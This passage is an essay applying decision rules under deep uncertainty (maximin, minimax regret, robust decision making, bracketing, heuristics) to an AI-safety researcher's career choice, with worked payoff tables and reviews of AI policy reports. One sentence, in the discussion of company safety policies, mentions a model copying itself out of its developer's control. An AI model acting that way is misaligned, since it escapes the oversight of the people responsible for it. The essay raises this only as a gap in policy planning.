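| | Soon | Middle | Late | Expected value at equal odds | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent work | 10 | 3 | 1 | 4.7 | 1 | 11 |
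| Building capacity | 1 | 6 | 12 | 6.3 | 1 | 9 |
| Mixture | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.7 | 5 | 6 |

If she gives each arrival date a probability of one third, building capacity has the highest expected value. But equal odds depend on how she divides up time, so they aren't neutral. If she splits "soon" into this year and next year and gives each of the four periods a quarter, "soon" gets half the probability. Urgent work then has the highest expected value at 6.0, compared with 5.75 for the mixture and 5.0 for building capacity.

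The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule, now called maximin, that ranks options by their worst outcomes and needs no probabilities. Urgent work and building capacity could each turn out to be worth only 1, while the mixture is never worth less than 5, so under maximin she should choose the mixture.

Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret. Her regret is the gap between what she gets and the most she could have got if she had known when AI would arrive. If she builds capacity and AI arrives soon, she gets 1 when she could have had 10, so her regret is 9. With the mixture, her largest possible regret is 6, which occurs if AI arrives late. This is the lowest maximum of the three options, so she should choose the mixture under this rule too.

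Someone who maximises expected value would rarely choose the mixture. Suppose the middle case has a one-third chance and AI arrives soon with probability p. Urgent work is then worth 9p + 5/3, building capacity is worth 10 − 11p, and the mixture is worth 17/3 whatever p is. Building capacity is best while p is below about 39%, the mixture is best from there up to about 44%, and urgent work is best above that. The mixture is therefore a kind of insurance, and when all three cases are equally likely it yields two-thirds of a unit less on average than building capacity.

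Maximin can make her give up far too much for that protection. If building capacity were worth 600 in the middle case and 1,200 in the late one, she would still have to choose the mixture, because building capacity would still be worth only 1 if AI came soon. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, describes maximin decisions as often too conservative. The rule also stops working if she adds a future in which AI destroys everything whatever she does, because all three options then have the same worst case. Minimax regret still works, since she has nothing to regret in a future she couldn't have changed.

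But minimax regret is odd too, because adding an option she wouldn't choose can reverse her choice between two others. Suppose she hears of a very long-range project worth 0 if AI comes soon, 0 in the middle case and 16 if it comes late. Her largest regret with the mixture rises to 10, because she could have had 16 instead of 6. Her largest regret with building capacity is still 9, so she should now build capacity.

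Both rules can also lead her to a bad compromise. Suppose dividing her time is less productive than she expected, and the mixture is worth only 5, 4 and 5. It still has the best worst case and the smallest maximum regret. But if she tossed a coin between urgent work and building capacity, she could expect 5.5, 4.5 or 6.5, depending on the date, which is better than the mixture for every date. Elliott Thornley made this point about options that are never best. Before she accepts a compromise because it feels safe, she should check that it beats an even chance of each extreme for at least one date.

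### Testing a plan against many futures

Three scenarios are too few to describe the next twenty years. In the RAND book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) proposed using computers to consider anywhere from hundreds to millions of futures. Their method, robust decision making, is meant to find near-term actions that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures and by the standards of people with different values.

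The analysts first list the available actions, the uncertainties nobody controls, the measures of success and the relationships between them. They turn these into a computer model and run each plan through many combinations of assumptions. Each run shows what would follow from one set of assumptions and isn't a forecast.

Next they look for the conditions under which a plan fails. They might find, for example, that it fails mostly when growth is fast and a technology stays expensive. They revise the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again the same way. The revised plan is usually adaptive, meaning that it specifies what to do now, which signposts to watch for, and what to do if they appear.

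Lempert and his co-authors tried this on global sustainable development and found that no fixed strategy was robust. They then tested No Increase, a strategy with a near-term milestone, and identified the future in which it did worst. That led them to another strategy, Safety Valve, and they looked for its worst case too.

In an earlier study, David Robalino and Robert Lempert examined whether governments should tax carbon, subsidise cleaner technology, or do both. Their model had thirty uncertain inputs. They generated 1,611 futures, all consistent with economic history from 1950 to 2000, in which projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Combining taxes and subsidies was robust both by minimax regret and by the range of futures in which it did well.

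Maximin judges a plan only by its worst outcome. Counting the futures in which a plan is good enough avoids this, but someone still has to decide what is good enough. In the researcher's table, the mixture passes at all three dates if she requires at least 5 units, and at none if she requires 7. The choice of futures matters too. If a modeller includes many futures in which AI arrives late, plans that suit late arrival will pass more often, much as if the modeller had given late arrival a high probability. The method can't remove these judgements, but it makes them visible so that people can argue about them.

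### Robustness in AI policy

People have begun to apply this way of thinking to AI, mostly without the simulations. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) restates the general case, arguing that experts who rely on predictions can undermine trust and lead policymakers to worse decisions. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends giving regulators the resources to act early and scale up their response, and making rules that adapt quickly to changing conditions.

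*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) uses robust decision making to criticise AI companies' safety policies. These policies require stronger safeguards when clear internal triggers are met, such as a model reaching a dangerous level of capability. They contain much less about events outside the company or problems that cross categories. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's control but fail to improve itself, leaving nobody sure how dangerous it was.

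Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would record what they would do in given scenarios, what would trigger those actions and what resources they would commit. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. One reason for the registry is that uncertainty about how others will respond discourages cooperation. In experiments modelled on climate negotiations, cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Mengesha argues for the registry but doesn't test it.

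RAND has also run exercises in which participants respond to an imagined AI crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) uses one to suggest capabilities the US government should develop, including early warning of biological threats. Rich Girven, who co-wrote the report, says such exercises can help officials find blind spots and design measures that hold up under uncertainty. The exercises can expose a bad assumption, but one with only a few scenarios can't show how often a plan would fail across thousands.

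*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by Frelinger and Mueller at RAND (2026), comes closest to a robust strategy for a whole country. They argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and keeping as many long-term options open as possible. They distinguish this from trying to win the AI race or to slow it down.

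*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes a think tank, consultancy or software project to do the full computation, and reports no known attempt to do this for AI governance. It compares planning for the most likely scenarios to preparing for a game of Othello by predicting every move, which becomes useless once the opponent makes an unlikely one. A better-prepared player would test a general strategy in billions of games, find that it does badly in the endgame, and work out a response before getting there. However, simulated Othello games follow the same fixed rules as real ones, while a model of AI governance would rely on its makers' guesses about how governments and companies behave. The proposal acknowledges that if several think tanks used the same model, they might all make the same mistakes.

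### What one person can borrow

The researcher can't usefully simulate thousands of versions of her career, because she has no model of how her work affects AI. She can still use an older method that RAND developed to help the US Army adjust its plans after the Cold War, and that became part of robust decision making. The planner identifies the assumptions that would make a plan fail if they were false, then asks which of them might become false while the plan is under way.

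For the doctorate, two such assumptions are that she will have several years to use what she learns, and that AI won't be doing this kind of research itself by the time she graduates. She can make the second safer by choosing a topic that calls for judgement. She can hedge against the first failing by staying in touch with the employer who offered her the job. She can also choose a signpost that would make her leave early.

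The table shows how much this might be worth. Suppose she starts by building capacity and switches to urgent work if METR finds the same speed-up at other companies that it found at Anthropic. If AI is coming soon, she has a 60% chance of seeing this signpost in time. Switching then is worth 7, compared with 10 for doing urgent work from the start. If AI isn't coming soon, she has a 10% chance of switching because of a false alarm, in which case she gets only what urgent work is worth in that future.

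Her plan is now worth 4.6 if AI comes soon, 5.7 in the middle case and 10.9 if it comes late. If the three cases are equally likely, it averages about 7.1, more than any of the three original options. Her largest regret is 5.4, lower than with the mixture, and her worst case is only slightly worse than the mixture's. A good signpost therefore gives her most of the mixture's protection against bad outcomes without making her divide her time from the start.

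The plan's value depends on the researcher seeing the signpost in time. If her chance of doing so is 20% instead of 60%, the plan is worth 2.2 when AI comes soon, and its average falls to just under 6.3, slightly less than ignoring the signpost and continuing to build. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* warns that when everyone involved has reasons for secrecy, a signpost may appear only when it is already time to act. METR could measure the speed-up at Anthropic only because the company gave its staff access. The researcher should prefer signposts she can observe without anyone's permission, even if they are cruder.

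Before she starts, she should also write down what she will do. After three years of a doctorate, she will have friends in her department and a half-finished thesis, and may find reasons to think the signpost doesn't count. She could give the plan to someone who would hold her to it, which is a small version of Mengesha's registry.

### Setting aside what she cannot weigh

Robust decision making still requires her to say how well each plan does in each future. If she is clueless about some effects in every future, she might instead leave those effects out. Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni developed a rule of this kind, called bracketing, in 2025.

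Suppose a donor is considering a charity that distributes malaria nets. The nets will save lives over the next few years. They might also raise or lower the risk of human extinction, and the donor has no idea which. Under bracketing, the effects on extinction give the donor no reason for or against donating, but the saved lives are a reason to donate, so the donor should.

Bracketing doesn't assume that the unknown effects cancel out, so it avoids the objection that nothing justifies such an exact balance. The donor can accept that these effects may be enormous and that their expected value isn't zero, but declines to base a choice on them because they give no reason to prefer either option.

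Bracketing has an awkward result for people who work on AI, though. The effects they can weigh tend to be close and familiar, such as relieving someone's poverty this year, and they would have to set aside the effects of AI safety research on the future. DiGiovanni notes that bracketing therefore seems to favour near-term welfare. If the researcher adopts it because she can't choose between two AI jobs, it may follow that she should take neither.

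He also objects that the result depends on how she groups the effects. The donor could instead say that donating might raise the risk of extinction, making a future with an astronomical number of happy lives less likely, and then set everything else aside. The same rule would then count against donating.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that taking a job would change how fast the employer grows, with an effect, u, anywhere from −10 to 10. Compared with turning the job down:

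- the employer's safety team gains u
- a rival's safety team, which competes for the same staff, gains 3 − u
- the public gains −4 − u, because faster growth exposes more people to an unsafe product

She can't tell whether any of these effects, or their total of −1 − u, is good or bad. But the two safety teams together gain exactly 3, so she should take the job if she ignores the effect on the public. The employer's team and the public together lose exactly 4, so she should refuse it if she ignores the effect on the rival.

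A defender could say that the rule gives no answer when reasonable groupings lead to different choices. That is consistent, but the rule would then often give no answer when different groups' gains and losses are linked, as they usually are in a small industry. Deciding in advance to group effects by the people affected wouldn't help, since the example already groups them that way.

DiGiovanni's further doubt is that the donor still cares about the effects left out, so the case for donating is weaker than it would be if those effects canceled out. Bracketing is most persuasive for the researcher when she is choosing between similar options. If two employers would use her work in much the same way and one would help her finish it sooner, she can reasonably set the distant effects aside.

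### Simple rules of thumb

In 2020, David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen defended heuristics, or simple rules of thumb. They were responding to two worries about cluelessness, that people might be unable to decide anything and that they might have to spend absurd amounts of time investigating the long-run effects of ordinary choices. Thorstad and Mogensen distinguish between choosing the right option and choosing by a reasonable procedure. Someone who can't identify the best option can still follow a reasonable procedure, which may be one that ignores a lot of information.

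Part of their case is that a complicated method has more quantities to estimate, so with little data it will fit noise as if it were a pattern, which statisticians call overfitting. In 2009, the financial economists Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested 14 methods for dividing money among investments, and none consistently beat splitting it equally. They estimated that with 25 assets, the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data before it could be expected to beat an equal split.

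The researcher has far less data than an investor, so she might do better with a rule such as "work with the most capable people who will have you" than with a spreadsheet of twenty guessed probabilities. The rule also saves her weeks of deliberation.

DiGiovanni replies that following a heuristic, whether equal splitting or the rule that building skills is sensible, isn't in itself a reason to expect better total consequences. Investors know that equal splitting works because they can compare it with other methods over decades of returns, but nobody has a similar record for attempts to improve the far future.

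This is a strong reply to anyone who claims that heuristics show which career is best for the whole future. It is weaker against Thorstad and Mogensen, who mainly ask how much effort people should put into deciding. If the researcher has no reason to expect the spreadsheet to lead to better consequences than the rule of thumb, she may as well use the quicker method. The heuristic also has some evidence behind it for those of her goals that come with feedback, since she can find out whether people who join strong teams publish better work or get their methods into use.

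### Personal fit among good options

Holden Karnofsky's usual career advice is one such heuristic. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggests gathering several options, none obviously better for the world than the others, and choosing among them by personal fit and energy for the work. At some point, he says, impact estimates become so noisy that a person's sense of where they will thrive is more informative. He also thinks this approach is natural and unlikely to have unintended consequences, whereas it scares him when people force themselves into jobs they hate because the jobs look important in theory.

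The shrinkage described in an earlier section shows when he is right. For ratios, the correction factor is used as an exponent. Suppose the job's problem seems three times as important as the doctorate's, but this estimate is so noisy that its correction factor is 0.1. The corrected ratio is 3^0.1, or about 1.12. Suppose she also expects to be 1.5 times as productive in the doctorate, and this estimate is reliable enough for a factor of 0.8. That corrected ratio is 1.5^0.8, or about 1.38, which is larger than 1.12, so she should take the doctorate. The job's problem would have to seem about 26 times as important to outweigh the difference in fit. Fit is also easier to test than importance, for example through the trial research suggested earlier.

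But Karnofsky's advice applies after someone has made a first-order judgement. The options he had in mind came from a list of AI projects that excited him because he thought they would reduce risk. He added that he would have more opinions about relative impact if he and Wiblin discussed specific jobs. A talented engineer who chose purely by what energised them might end up making AI more capable as fast as possible, which Karnofsky presumably would not have put on his list.

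The screening matters because fit makes a person more effective at whatever the work does. If a project does harm, someone who is twice as good at it does twice as much harm. Karnofsky puts the odds that such work does good very close to even. If the possible gains and losses are equal, greater skill increases the expected benefit when the odds are slightly better than even and the expected harm when they are slightly worse. Fit can therefore be a reason to choose a project only once someone has some reason to think the project does more good than harm.

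She doesn't need precise forecasts for that. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* points out that imperfect predictions are still useful, because experts can often give specific reasons why a project is unlikely to help. She can ask three people to criticise each option, then drop any option with an objection nobody can answer. This uses first-order reasoning where it is most reliable, because it is easier to notice that a step in a plan won't work than to estimate how much good a sound plan will do. Where the experts disagree, she has to judge their arguments herself.

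Energy for the work also needs some checking. People find work exciting partly because their friends admire it, and what their friends admire can change in a year. Energy is better evidence of fit if it lasts through a month of the work's most tedious part.

### Rules that need no forecast

Some reasons for choosing don't depend on AI or on when it will arrive. If the researcher has promised to start the job in January, she has a reason to turn up, and she has a reason to tell the truth if the employer asks whether she plans to stay.

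How secure these reasons are depends on why she accepts them. Karnofsky suggested in 2014 that people who follow common-sense morality often get good results they didn't foresee. If that is her only reason to be honest, DiGiovanni's question about heuristics applies again, because she needs evidence that honesty improves the total consequences. If she instead thinks she owes the truth to the person she is speaking to, her reason doesn't depend on what happens in the long run.

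DiGiovanni thinks this differs from bracketing, though both set aside the consequences she can't weigh. The line between effects she can and can't weigh depends on how she groups them, but people have independent reasons to distinguish keeping her word from promoting everyone's good impartially. That seems right for promises and honesty, but she would need a forecast to know whether taking the job breaks a duty to avoid causing harm.

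These rules limit how she chooses much more than what she chooses. She can't accept the job while hiding that she plans to leave in six months, or exaggerate her results to get a doctoral place. But if she has made no promises yet, she can follow every such rule and still accept either offer.

They can also conflict with an adaptive plan. She might reach a signpost for leaving in the middle of a project she promised to finish, or learn of a danger she has agreed to keep confidential. She can avoid some of these conflicts by negotiating first. If she tells her supervisor beforehand what would make her leave, she can follow her plan without breaking her word. She should also find out what a confidentiality agreement covers before signing it, while she can still easily refuse.

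### Spreading people across scenarios

It is hard for one person to prepare for both early and late arrival of advanced AI, but in a group some members can do urgent work while others build capacity. People therefore sometimes argue that a community should do both kinds of work while each member specialises in one.

We can test this with two people, using the numbers in the table. If one does urgent work and the other builds capacity, together they produce 11 if AI comes soon, 9 in the middle case and 13 if it comes late. If both build capacity, they produce only 2 if AI comes soon. Splitting the work therefore protects the pair well whenever AI comes, although neither person's work would do so alone.

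But if both choose the original mixture, they produce 12, 10 and 12, which at two of the three dates is better than specialising. If dividing one's time reduces the mixture to 5, 4 and 5, specialising is better at every date. That is probably usual for work that takes years to learn, but less so for someone like a grant-maker, who can fund both kinds of work.

Uncertainty alone is also not enough reason to spread people across options. At equal odds, two people who both build capacity produce about 12.7 on average, while the two specialists produce 11. A group that cares only about expected value should put everyone on the best option unless each extra person adds less than the one before.

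Suppose, as in the earlier example of hedging, that one more person's value in a scenario is inversely proportional to the number already preparing for it. That person's expected value is then proportional to the scenario's probability divided by that number. Joining either side is equally valuable when the share of people preparing for each scenario matches its probability. A group of 100 that gives early arrival a 25% chance should therefore have 25 people preparing for it. If only 10 are doing so and the other 90 are preparing for late arrival, the next person adds three times as much by joining the 10, even though she thinks late arrival is three times as likely.

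To use this rule, she needs to know the probability and what everyone else is doing, but she can see only part of what others are doing. Funders and careers advisers see more, so they can better steer people towards neglected scenarios. Without their guidance, people who read the same forecasts may all move in the same direction at once, each believing they are filling a gap.

Karnofsky has suggested a similar division for AI companies, though not for timelines. Wiblin asked him whether people worried about AI should join the most reckless company, where they might be the only ones arguing for cheap precautions. Karnofsky answered that roughly eight or nine out of ten should join the most responsible company they can think of, and one or two should go elsewhere. He thinks people do better work among colleagues who share their concerns, and that companies should gain a recruiting advantage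 from being careful. A company that loses its safety staff may also move other employees into their jobs, so an outsider who joins might add less than she expects. Karnofsky's employer benefits from this advice, but the advice also seems to fit his account of people who joined the company that needed them more and were disappointed.

He suggested that people ask themselves where they fall in that distribution, or else choose at random. Randomising works well for large groups but badly for small ones. If ten people each have a 15% chance of going elsewhere, there is about a 20% chance that none of them will. Ten friends could avoid this by agreeing to send the one or two who would cope best with hostile colleagues.
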